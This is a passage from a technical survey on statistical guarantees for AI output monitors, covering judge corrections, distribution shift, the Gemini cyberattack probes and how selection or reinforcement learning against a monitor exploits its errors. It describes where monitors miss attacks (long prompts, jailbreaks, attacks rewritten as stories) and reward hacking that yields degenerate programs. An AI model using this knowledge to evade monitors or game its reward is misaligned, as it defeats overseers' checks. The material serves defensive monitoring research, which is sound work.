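The correction works even with a poor monitor, because the sample measures whatever bias the monitor has. A monitor that flagged a random 30% of answers would still give an unbiased estimate of the overall rate, but the standard error would be about 1.1 points, more than three times that of the oracle labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by weighting the monitor's verdicts according to how well they predict the oracle's. For a random monitor like this one, the weight is close to zero and the method relies on the oracle labels. For the service's actual monitor, the best weight is about 0.77, and the standard error falls slightly, from 0.22 to 0.21 points.

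The double-checked answers, like the calibration set, have to stay out of training. If labels are too scarce for that, developers can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It trains several models, each on a different part of the labels, and corrects each model with the labels it wasn't trained on.

The standard error formula also fails when disagreements are very rare. If the monitor and the oracle agreed on all 2,000 answers, the first variance would be zero, and the estimate would look almost perfectly precise. By the rule of three, bad answers that the monitor misses could still make up as much as 0.15% of the stream.

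### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly apply these corrections to language models that judge other models' answers, with the judge as the monitor and human labels replacing the oracle's. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested several corrections on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using human votes on 10% of the comparisons and the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 on the rest. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

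A 90% interval should contain the true rate in 90% of the splits. In three of the six pairings of a judge with a rival model, the interval from the judge's uncorrected verdicts never contained the true rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should, and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide.

But using the judges does not seem to have reduced the number of human labels needed. Each split used between 41 and 49 human votes, and the usual formula would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide from those votes alone. The judges' verdicts matched human votes too weakly to add much information, and estimating the correction from so few votes adds uncertainty.

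Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, studied when a judge is worth using. Their correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, works backward from the judge's error rates. In the terms used for monitors, it is

estimate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate)/(1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

For the invented service, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is (1.8% − 0.41%)/(1 − 0.30 − 0.0041), or 2.0%. Estimating the judge's two error rates from the 2,000 double-checked answers gives a standard error of 0.29 points, barely better than the 0.31 from the oracle labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than this estimator for any imperfect judge. But the Rogan–Gladen estimator stays accurate if the base rate changes after calibration, as long as the judge's two error rates do not.

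Lee and colleagues derive a condition for this correction to beat human labels alone. It implies that if a judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers but right less than 85% of the time, the correction can't beat human labels at any base rate. At a base rate of 2%, the judge has to be right about 98% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

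Sometimes developers need to show only that a failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (*Noisy but Valid*, 2026) convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate the judge reports, then tighten that second limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge's errors. They compared this test with others using 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts. Every practical method was much less likely to approve a good model than a test given the judge's exact error rates. With so few human labels, collecting more judge verdicts helps little, because most of the uncertainty is about how often the judge is wrong.

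The human labels and the reported rate may also refer to different units. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the correction to search results, where people label individual documents but developers report a score for each query. The invented service would face the same problem if its oracle labeled individual references.

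## What happens to the bound when the inputs change

Limits computed from a calibration set hold for the distribution the set came from, but traffic rarely stays the same. Users bring new topics, developers release new models, and oracles get updated. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs developers used to train or test a monitor and those it receives in use. Developers can also cause it by selecting outputs with the monitor or training a model on its scores.

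### Three kinds of change

New kinds of input may arrive, such as legal questions at a service that used to get only medical ones. The oracle would judge each answer as before, but the mix of answers would change. The monitor may be much worse at judging the new answers, so the bounds on its misses, false alarms and average error can all fail.

The base rate can also change while the bad answers still resemble the old bad answers and the good ones still resemble the old good ones. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate then stay the same, because each describes only one of these groups, but anything that depends on the mix changes. If the share of bad answers in the invented service doubled to 4%, the monitor would still miss 30% of them, which would now be 12,000 a day, and its average error would rise from 1% to 1.6%. It would flag 3.2% of all answers. Adding the old correction of 0.2 percentage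 points would give an estimated base rate of 3.4%, which is too low, while the Rogan–Gladen estimator would give the correct 4%.

In practice, the base rate seldom changes alone. A new model that invents references more often may also invent more convincing ones.

Finally, the oracle's verdicts can change while the inputs stay the same. The operator of a search-based oracle may switch search engines, or a company may revise its rules on what counts as harmful. Suppose an update makes the invented service's oracle reject another 0.5% of answers, all of which the monitor passes. The oracle now rejects 25,000 answers a day and the monitor misses 11,000 of them, so the miss rate rises from 30% to 44%. This change doesn't show up in unlabeled traffic, so developers can discover it only by getting new labels.

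| Earlier result | New kinds of input | New base rate only | New verdicts from the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the miss rate or false-alarm rate | Can fail | Holds | Can fail |
| Limit on the average error | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Share of flags that are correct | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Prediction-powered estimate with an old correction | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
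| Rogan–Gladen estimate with old error rates | Can fail | Holds | Can fail |

A sound proof checker stays sound whatever proofs people give it, because soundness doesn't depend on the distribution of inputs. For a learned monitor, a bound computed from past traffic doesn't cover inputs unlike that traffic, and people who deliberately look for the monitor's weak points can produce such inputs.

### The general bound and why it is often empty

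If the oracle's verdicts stay the same, the monitor's new error rate has a simple limit:

new error ≤ old error + total variation distance

The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of items. The items on which the monitor disagrees with the oracle form one such set, so their probability can't rise by more than this distance.

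Suppose 3% of the invented service's traffic is of a new kind and the rest is unchanged. The distance is then 3%, and the bound allows an error rate of 4%, or 40,000 errors a day. If the base rate of bad answers is still 2%, a monitor that passed everything would make only 20,000 errors a day, so the bound provides no evidence that the monitor works.

The monitor could be wrong about all 30,000 of the new answers. With its usual errors on the rest, it would make 39,700 errors a day, so a better proof alone wouldn't lower the limit much. Proving a limit below 39,700 requires a further assumption about the new answers or some labels for them.

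The miss rate can change even more, because new kinds of input may contain a large share of the bad answers. If 20% of the new answers have a fabricated reference, they add 6,000 bad answers to the 19,400 in the rest of the traffic. The new kind of input then makes up 3% of the traffic but 24% of the bad answers. If the monitor misses all 6,000, its overall miss rate rises from 30% to 47%.

Developers usually can't measure the total variation distance either. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that finite samples don't give an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions. Two samples of long answers will probably have no answer in common, even if they come from the same distribution.

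Their alternative considers only the sets on which two monitors from a chosen class can disagree, such as the class of all linear probes. Their bound is

new error ≤ old error + largest difference over those sets + λ

Here λ is the smallest sum of error on the old inputs and error on the new inputs that any single monitor in the class achieves, so it is small if one monitor could do well on both. Developers can estimate the middle term from unlabeled samples by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better the classifier does, the larger the difference between the two sets of inputs.

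This bound is easier to estimate but often no more useful. If the class can pick out the 3% of answers that are of a new kind, the middle term is again at least 3%. λ also depends on the oracle's verdicts on new inputs, and developers with enough of those verdicts could measure the monitor's error there directly.

The theorem also adds an allowance for sampling error. For a linear probe with about 8,200 weights, a million unlabeled answers from each distribution give an allowance of about 195 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 67 billion answers from each distribution, or more than 180 years of the invented service's traffic. The theorem therefore gives no assurance here. But the constants in such theorems are loose, so these figures don't show that the probe would fail.

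### Reweighting the calibration set

If developers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can sometimes correct for it. Let w(x) be the probability density of an item x under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, prove that conformal limits stay valid if each calibration item counts in proportion to w. To limit the miss rate to α, developers choose the highest threshold for which

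(total weight of the missed items + w(x)) / (total weight of all calibration items + w(x)) ≤ α

where the calibration items are all bad and x is the new item. If all the weights are 1, this is the earlier rule, (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

For example, the earlier monitor misses 20% of bad answers in Finnish and none in other languages. If the Finnish share of bad answers rises from 5% to 50% and nothing else changes, the overall miss rate rises from 1% to 10%. A calibration set of 300 bad answers from the old traffic would contain about 15 in Finnish, and the monitor would miss 3 of them. To match the new traffic, each Finnish answer gets a weight of 50/5 = 10 and each of the others a weight of 50/95 ≈ 0.53. The missed answers then have a total weight of 30 out of 300, which gives the correct rate of 10%.

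This correction makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on a few answers. The effective sample size, commonly calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², is 57 here, so the 300 labels give about as much precision as 57 labels from the new traffic. A strict limit may be impossible to meet without flagging everything. For a new answer in Finnish, w(x) alone contributes 10/310, or 3.2%, so a service that wanted a 1% limit would have to flag every Finnish answer until it had more labels.

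The theorem assumes that the oracle's verdict on any given item has not changed, that developers know w up to a constant factor, and that every input that occurs now was possible before. The last assumption excludes entirely new kinds of input, because no old label can be reweighted to represent them.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, each with five features. They built intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After they artificially shifted the inputs, the ordinary intervals contained it 82.2% of the time, while intervals with the correct weights contained it 90.8%.

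Weights estimated from unlabeled data worked about as well (91.0%). To get them, the researchers trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and used p/(1 − p) as the weight, where p is the estimated probability that an input is new. One type of classifier sometimes estimated p as exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers capped p at 0.99.

This problem is probably much worse with text or activations, which have thousands of dimensions instead of five. A strong classifier might recognize new answers by a date or a habitual phrase that has nothing to do with whether they are right. A few calibration items would then get nearly all the weight.

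The monitor can be any neural network, because the weights affect only the calibration set. Reweighting is practical when the proportions of a few broad categories, such as languages, change but the inputs within each category stay the same. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives bounds that hold for every shift in a chosen set, so developers could cover any change in the mix of ten languages without knowing in advance which change will occur.

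### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Instead of predicting how the inputs will change, a monitor can decline to judge unfamiliar ones and leave them to the oracle. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, show how to do this with a guarantee for any new distribution. Their algorithm, Rejectron, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on labeled examples from the old distribution.
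2. Collect a batch of unlabeled new inputs. Search for a second classifier of the same class that agrees with the first on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two classifiers disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs until no classifier disagrees with the first one on more than a share ε of the batch.

This works because the algorithm assumes that the oracle's rule belongs to the class. That rule agrees with the first classifier on all the training examples. If the classifier were still wrong on more than ε of the batch, the search would find the oracle's rule, or another that disagrees with the classifier at least as often, and continue. The algorithm also never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on inputs that resemble the training examples.

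With n labeled old inputs and n unlabeled new ones, the theorem limits wrong verdicts to 2ε of new inputs and abstentions to ε of old ones, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

Here d is the VC dimension of the class, which measures how many different patterns of verdicts the class can produce. For linear probes, d is roughly the number of weights.

No fixed limit on abstentions can hold for all new inputs, because the right response to a completely unfamiliar stream may be to abstain on all of it. But the abstention rate is at most ε plus the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions. In the invented service, a 3% change could cause up to 30,000 extra oracle checks a day, at a cost of $3,000. For the same change, the general bound allows up to 30,000 extra errors a day.

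The theorem isn't practical for neural networks. Even for a linear probe with 8,200 weights, reducing ε to 1% would take about 16 billion labels, which would cost the invented service $1.6 billion, and the guarantee would still allow an error rate of 2%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some problems error can't fall faster than in proportion to √(d/n), while without distribution shift it can fall in proportion to d/n.

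The assumption that the oracle's rule belongs to the class can also fail. For example, a monitor without web access can't reproduce a search-based oracle exactly. Suppose the best monitor in the class disagrees with the oracle on a share η of both old and new inputs. In the worst case, no method can then keep both the error rate on new inputs and the abstention rate on old ones below √(η/8). If η is 1%, that is 3.5%, or 35,000 answers a day for the invented service. The algorithm also needs a way to find the classifier with the fewest errors, which is computationally hard even for some simple classes.

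In their experiments, the researchers used a much simpler method. They trained one classifier to recognize handwritten lowercase letters and another to tell old inputs from new ones, and the method abstained on inputs that the second classifier labeled as new. When half the letters in a batch were uppercase, the method kept errors low while rejecting few lowercase letters. It can work with neural networks, but it doesn't have the theorem's guarantee.

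A monitor that abstains can also become expensive. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Their own detector abstained on 51% of cases to meet its error limit. At that rate, the invented service would spend more than $50,000 a day on its oracle.

### Testing a new batch before trusting the monitor

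A coarser approach is to accept or reject a whole batch of new inputs. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines an algorithm that receives labeled old inputs and unlabeled new ones. If it accepts the new inputs, it returns a classifier that, with high probability, has error at most ε on the new distribution. It must also accept with high probability when the old and new distributions are the same, so it can't reject everything.

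One of their methods computes the average of each feature, and of each product of up to k features, on the new inputs. It rejects if any of these differs much from its average on the old inputs. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the old labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the verdict. The squared difference between two such polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average hardly changes if the averages of the products match. An error rate measured on the old inputs then carries over to the new ones.

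The theorem assumes nothing about the new inputs, but most of its results require the old inputs to follow a normal distribution or be uniformly distributed strings of bits. Polynomials must also approximate the oracle's rule well, as they do when it is a small decision tree or a rule that a linear probe can represent. If no classifier in the class fits both the old and new labels, the error bound grows with λ, which Klivans and colleagues prove is unavoidable.

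A language model's activations do not generally follow such a distribution, and there are too many of them. With 8,192 activations, there are about 34 million products of two and about 190 trillion products of four.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to small neural networks that predict numbers. For one type of network with a single hidden layer, the required computation grows at a manageable (polynomial) rate if the old inputs are bounded and meet a further condition. For deeper networks, it can grow extremely fast. The algorithm trains its own predictor, so it can't certify a monitor that developers have already trained in the usual way.

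Better algorithms alone are unlikely to remove these assumptions. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the old inputs can have any distribution, testing whole batches is computationally about as hard as abstaining on single items. Even for linear classifiers, an efficient method for either would solve problems that researchers believe are intractable.

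They also found a way around this for linear classifiers by letting the algorithm choose inputs and ask for their labels. Developers who have an oracle can do this in principle. But the algorithm asks about artificial points. For a probe, these would be lists of activations that may not correspond to any text the oracle could check.

Developers can still use the basic idea as an alarm by regularly training a classifier to tell last month's inputs from this month's, and collecting new labels when it succeeds. The alarm also goes off for harmless changes, and a month without an alarm doesn't bound the monitor's error.

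### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show that a monitor can fail badly on a new kind of input and that changing its design can help a great deal. The Google DeepMind researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts had labeled the short attack prompts.

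Nearly all the training prompts were short, but users can send Gemini prompts of up to about a million tokens. To test long prompts, the researchers combined short requests with large amounts of public code. They put the attacks at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code.

The table shows which kinds of prompt the researchers used for training and for setting the threshold. It also shows the error rates of three probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they prompted to act as a monitor. They tested every monitor on all nine kinds of prompt.

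| Kind of prompt | Training | Setting the threshold | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Rolling probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | Yes | Yes | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, harmless security questions | Yes | No | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | Yes | No | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
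| Long, ordinary | No | No | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Misses** | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Yes | No | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long attacks | No | No | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | No | No | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

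The averaging probe scores every token and takes the mean. A 200-token attack in a million-token prompt gets 0.02% of the weight, so the probe misses almost all attacks in long prompts. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but in a long prompt the many harmless tokens still outweigh the harmful ones.

The rolling probe avoids this. It calculates a weighted average for each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest as the prompt's score. A short attack then gets about the same score however much code surrounds it.

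Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because every additional token is another chance for one. One probe in the study, which combined the scores of the highest-scoring single tokens, missed none of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 82% of long ordinary prompts.

Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long ordinary prompts, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. After trying about 2,500 designs, it produced probes that also use maximums, the best of which was about as accurate overall as the rolling probe.

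A test without distribution shift would not have shown which probe to choose. On public datasets with training and test items from the same distribution, the attention probe was among the best, with a median AUC of about 0.98.

The rolling probe missed about a quarter of attacks spread over a conversation, perhaps partly because the training data included only 41 such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both but still missed 21% of the rewritten attacks. The researchers chose the rolling probe partly because of its test results, so its 3.0% miss rate on long attacks may be somewhat too low.

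The researchers then combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies a prompt on its own when its score is very low or very high, and Flash classifies the rest. When Flash classified 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower overall error than either monitor alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The paper also reports that a combination can beat Flash at about 1/50 of its cost. That figure probably describes a different setting, because running Flash on 8% of prompts would cost about 1/12 as much as running it on all of them if the prompts were equally long.

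Combining the probe with Flash helps with new kinds of input only if the probe gives them uncertain scores. If the probe gives long attacks very low scores, Flash never receives them. Google has since used the study's findings to deploy probes in its Gemini products.

### Testing on held-out kinds of input

Developers can look for such failures before releasing a monitor by holding out whole kinds of input. They list the ways traffic could change, such as language, length, topic, number of turns, or the model that wrote the answer. For each kind of input, they train the monitor and set its threshold without any examples of that kind, then measure misses and false alarms on it alone.

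Random splits don't test whether the bound holds for new kinds of input, because every kind then appears in both the training and test data. A held-out set can also be compromised if its items are related to training items. Kramár and colleagues built their long attacks from short ones, and found that 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks matched prompts in the training data. They excluded these from the test, which left 436.

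Developers should report the result for each kind of input separately. Kramár and colleagues also give each monitor an overall error, which counts false alarms on ordinary prompts much more heavily than misses. The attention probe's overall error was only 3.5%, although it missed 88% of long attacks.

Training from several random starting points also helps, because some differences between kinds may be due to chance. Mohammad and colleagues compared verdicts on cases that differed only in ways that shouldn't matter, and found that more than 80% of the inconsistency came from random variation between runs.

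Finding a large failure takes far fewer labels than proving a tight limit. For the invented service, if 2% of answers of one kind are bad, finding 60 bad ones takes about 3,000 labels and costs $300. If the monitor misses 18 of the 60, the upper limit on its miss rate for that kind is about 41% at 95% confidence. This doesn't confirm the 35% limit in the service's guarantee, but it rules out a failure as large as the attention probe's. Testing ten kinds this way would cost $3,000.

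If the monitor fails on one kind of answer, developers can label more examples of it and retrain, but they then need other held-out kinds to test the new monitor on unfamiliar input. Until the new monitor is ready, the service can send every answer of that kind to the oracle, which costs $3,000 a day if the kind makes up 3% of traffic.

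## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to pass the monitor

A calibration set usually contains answers that a model gave without influence from the monitor. Once a service uses the monitor to choose among answers or to train the model, bounds computed from that set may no longer hold.

### Trying again until an answer passes

Suppose a service has the model answer again whenever the monitor flags an answer, and delivers the first one that passes. For a given request, let p be the chance that a single answer is right, a the chance that the monitor passes a right answer, and f the chance that it passes a wrong one. Each try produces a right answer that passes with probability p·a, and a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − p)·f. The service discards everything else, so the share of delivered answers that are right is

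p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f)

The number of tries does not appear in this formula. More tries make it likelier that the service delivers something, but not that it delivers something right. These are the results for a monitor that passes 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones:

| Chance that a single answer is right | Average tries until one passes | Share of delivered answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
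| 50% | 2 | 98% |
| 5% | 15 | 71% |
| 0.5% | 41 | 19% |

With a sound proof checker, f is zero, so every delivered proof is valid however rarely the model finds one.

Retrying until an answer passes can let more bad answers through than withholding flagged ones. Suppose 1% of requests to the invented service are so hard that 90% of their answers contain a fabricated reference, compared with about 1.1% for other requests. This gives the usual 20,000 bad answers a day. If the service withholds everything the monitor flags, 6,000 bad answers reach users. If it retries until something passes, about 73% of the answers it delivers to the hard requests are bad, and the daily total reaching users rises to about 10,600. The total rises because retrying gives the monitor many more bad answers to check, and it still misses 30% of them.

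Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. They used its original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the truth, and sampled at least 200 programs per task from each of several language models. Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the larger set if a weaker model had written them. Some models therefore could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. Most of the effect came from tasks whose original tests were poor.

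The best number of tries depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c, delivering an answer is better than delivering nothing only if its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. With the monitor in the table, the model reaches that threshold only if it is right more than about 8% of the time on a single try.

Stroebl and colleagues found that with this penalty for a wrong answer, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they compared. Easy tasks pass within a few tries, so later tries go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. For some model families, the share of passing programs that were wrong rose slowly with more tries, and many more tries were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

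### How the true score rises and then falls

In best-of-N, the service delivers the highest-scoring of N answers. Like reinforcement learning, this favors answers that the monitor overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how this affects real quality. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold model*, instead. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer in each pair the gold model scored higher. They then optimized a language model against each small model's score (the *proxy score*) and tracked the gold model's score (the *gold score*).

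They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the optimized model π:

KL = average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y from π

The unit is the nat. For best-of-N, the usual formula is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the original model's gold score set to zero, two curves fitted the gold scores well:

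Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly further optimization erodes them. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

| | Distance d at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | Twice the peak distance |
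| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | β × the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

Under best-of-N, the gold score falls slowly after its peak as candidates are added. If it peaks at N = 100, the formula predicts that the gain disappears only at about 5 million candidates. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but the formula has passed one test of extrapolation. The researchers chose it using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

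Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher. More data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. In one test, using four times as many comparisons brought an improvement, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

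Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain. Developers can therefore infer little about a safe KL limit for one method from a safe limit for the other.

Gao and colleagues think the decline happens because optimization produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the decline, because if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores would raise the gold score by less than the proxy score but never lower it.

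The experiment compares a monitor only with its oracle, the gold model, so any errors the gold model makes are in addition to those measured. The researchers did not expect their models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can. In general, training a model against a monitor can remove the signs the monitor relies on while the behavior it is supposed to detect continues.

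### Matching the optimization to the number of labels

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gold score depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They consider a pool of possible answers whose gold scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the optimized model stays within K nats of the original, the average gain in gold score is at most

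σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2qM)))

where q is the share of answers in the pool that are relevant to a given request. The first limit, K, applies because a model that stays close to the original can't concentrate on the very best answers. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest.

Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of M, further optimization can't raise this ceiling, so the KL budget should grow by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in labels. Best-of-N uses about ln N − 1 nats, so N can grow roughly in proportion to M. The returns from labels diminish quickly. If q is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 38%.

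To test the rule, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Because the first two fits were so close, this result supports slow growth more than the exact formula. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted significantly better than ln M when the labels were noise-free.

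The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied requests. Every request supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two requests and the largest covered 1,000. A developer who collects more labels on the same requests may gain less. The researchers used best-of-N and approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing answers, instead of training a language model with it. None of the labels came from people.

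The formula limits the gain, but it doesn't predict where the gold score starts to fall, so developers still have to find that point by measuring.

### A learned verifier compared with running the program

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared a learned monitor with the exact check, or oracle, that it imitated. Each of 60 tasks had a hidden program made of four arithmetic steps, such as "add 1" or "square". The oracle ran a candidate program on eight inputs, and the score was the share of outputs that matched the hidden program's. The monitor was a linear formula based on counts of steps and pairs of adjacent steps. The researchers fitted it separately for each task on 1,000 random programs that the oracle had scored.

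With one candidate, the average true score was 0.079. When the oracle selected from 2,048 candidates, the average rose to 0.831. When the monitor selected, the average true score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048, about 13% of the oracle's score, although the monitor's own score kept rising.

The researchers then tested whether new labels would help. In each of ten rounds, they took the 32 programs that the monitor rated highest out of 512, scored them with the oracle, and refitted the monitor with the new labels. The true score of the monitor's top choice rose from 0.154 to 0.306 with refitting and fell to 0.125 without it. The new labels helped because they covered the programs that the monitor was most likely to overrate.

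This setting is tiny, with six possible steps and about 46,000 candidate programs, and the monitor is far simpler than a language model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with ten steps and about 10 billion possible programs, the collapse did not recur. The true score of the simple monitor's choices reached 0.191 at 256 candidates and was 0.184 at 4,096, a difference that could easily be chance. With a stronger monitor, the true score was still rising at 4,096 candidates. Refitting helped both monitors.

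A simple model explains a plateau or a slow rise better than a collapse. If the standardized monitor and true scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the true score equals ρ times the monitor's score plus unrelated noise. The noise still averages zero when we choose the candidate with the highest monitor score, so the monitor achieves exactly ρ times the oracle's gain for any number of candidates N. In the larger experiment, the simple monitor had a correlation of about 0.5 but achieved only 0.32 of the oracle's value at 4,096 candidates. Its errors were therefore not just unrelated noise, and selection favored candidates that it overrated by more than the model predicts.

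Language models acting as judges showed a milder version of the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Python programs without running them. When it chose between two candidates, its choices were worth 84% as much as those made using the real tests. When it chose among 32, they were worth 73% as much. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure fell from 86% to 82%, which could be chance. The programs were ordinary attempts at the task and weren't meant to deceive the judge, but Haiku's largest overestimate among the 32 attempts at each problem still averaged 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

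Reinforcement learning did much more damage. Training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps on the score of a simple, fixed monitor raised that score from 0.44 to 0.62. The score from running the tests first rose to 0.62, then fell to 0.06 as the model began to write degenerate programs of about 17 tokens. Refitting the monitor to a sample of executed programs during training kept the final test score at 0.40, compared with 0.46 when the tests themselves supplied the reward. Each method was run only once.

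### Why a small average error is not enough

A monitor can be accurate on nearly all ordinary answers and still fail when a service uses it to select. Suppose that 1,000 of the 6,000 bad answers the invented service's monitor misses each day get a higher score than any good answer. They make up 0.1% of all answers. If they are spread evenly over requests, best-of-N delivers one whenever at least one of the N candidates is of this kind, which has probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ:

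| Candidates per request | Chance of delivering an overrated bad answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The monitor's average error on single answers is 1% in every row.

Part of the original guarantee still holds under best-of-N selection. Choosing among N candidates can make any given answer at most N times as likely. If 0.6% of single answers are bad ones that the monitor misses, then at most 4.8% of the answers delivered under best-of-8 will be. This limit holds for any monitor, but it becomes useless at large N. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because a model can learn to give an answer that the monitor overrates every time.

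Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a more general result. Let ε² be the average squared difference between the monitor's score and the true score on the original model's answers, with scores between 0 and 1. Let C measure how rare good answers are, so that C is 10 if one answer in ten is good and the good ones are equally good. Compared with always giving a good answer, best-of-N loses at most about

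C · ln(1/ε)/N + √(N · ε²)

up to constant factors, once N is large enough. The first term shrinks as more candidates make it likelier that one of them is good. The second grows because more candidates also make it likelier that one of them is badly overrated. The researchers also construct cases where the loss really does grow roughly in proportion to √(N · ε²). A small ε on ordinary answers therefore can't guarantee a small loss after selection unless developers also limit N.

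### Why a KL penalty can fail

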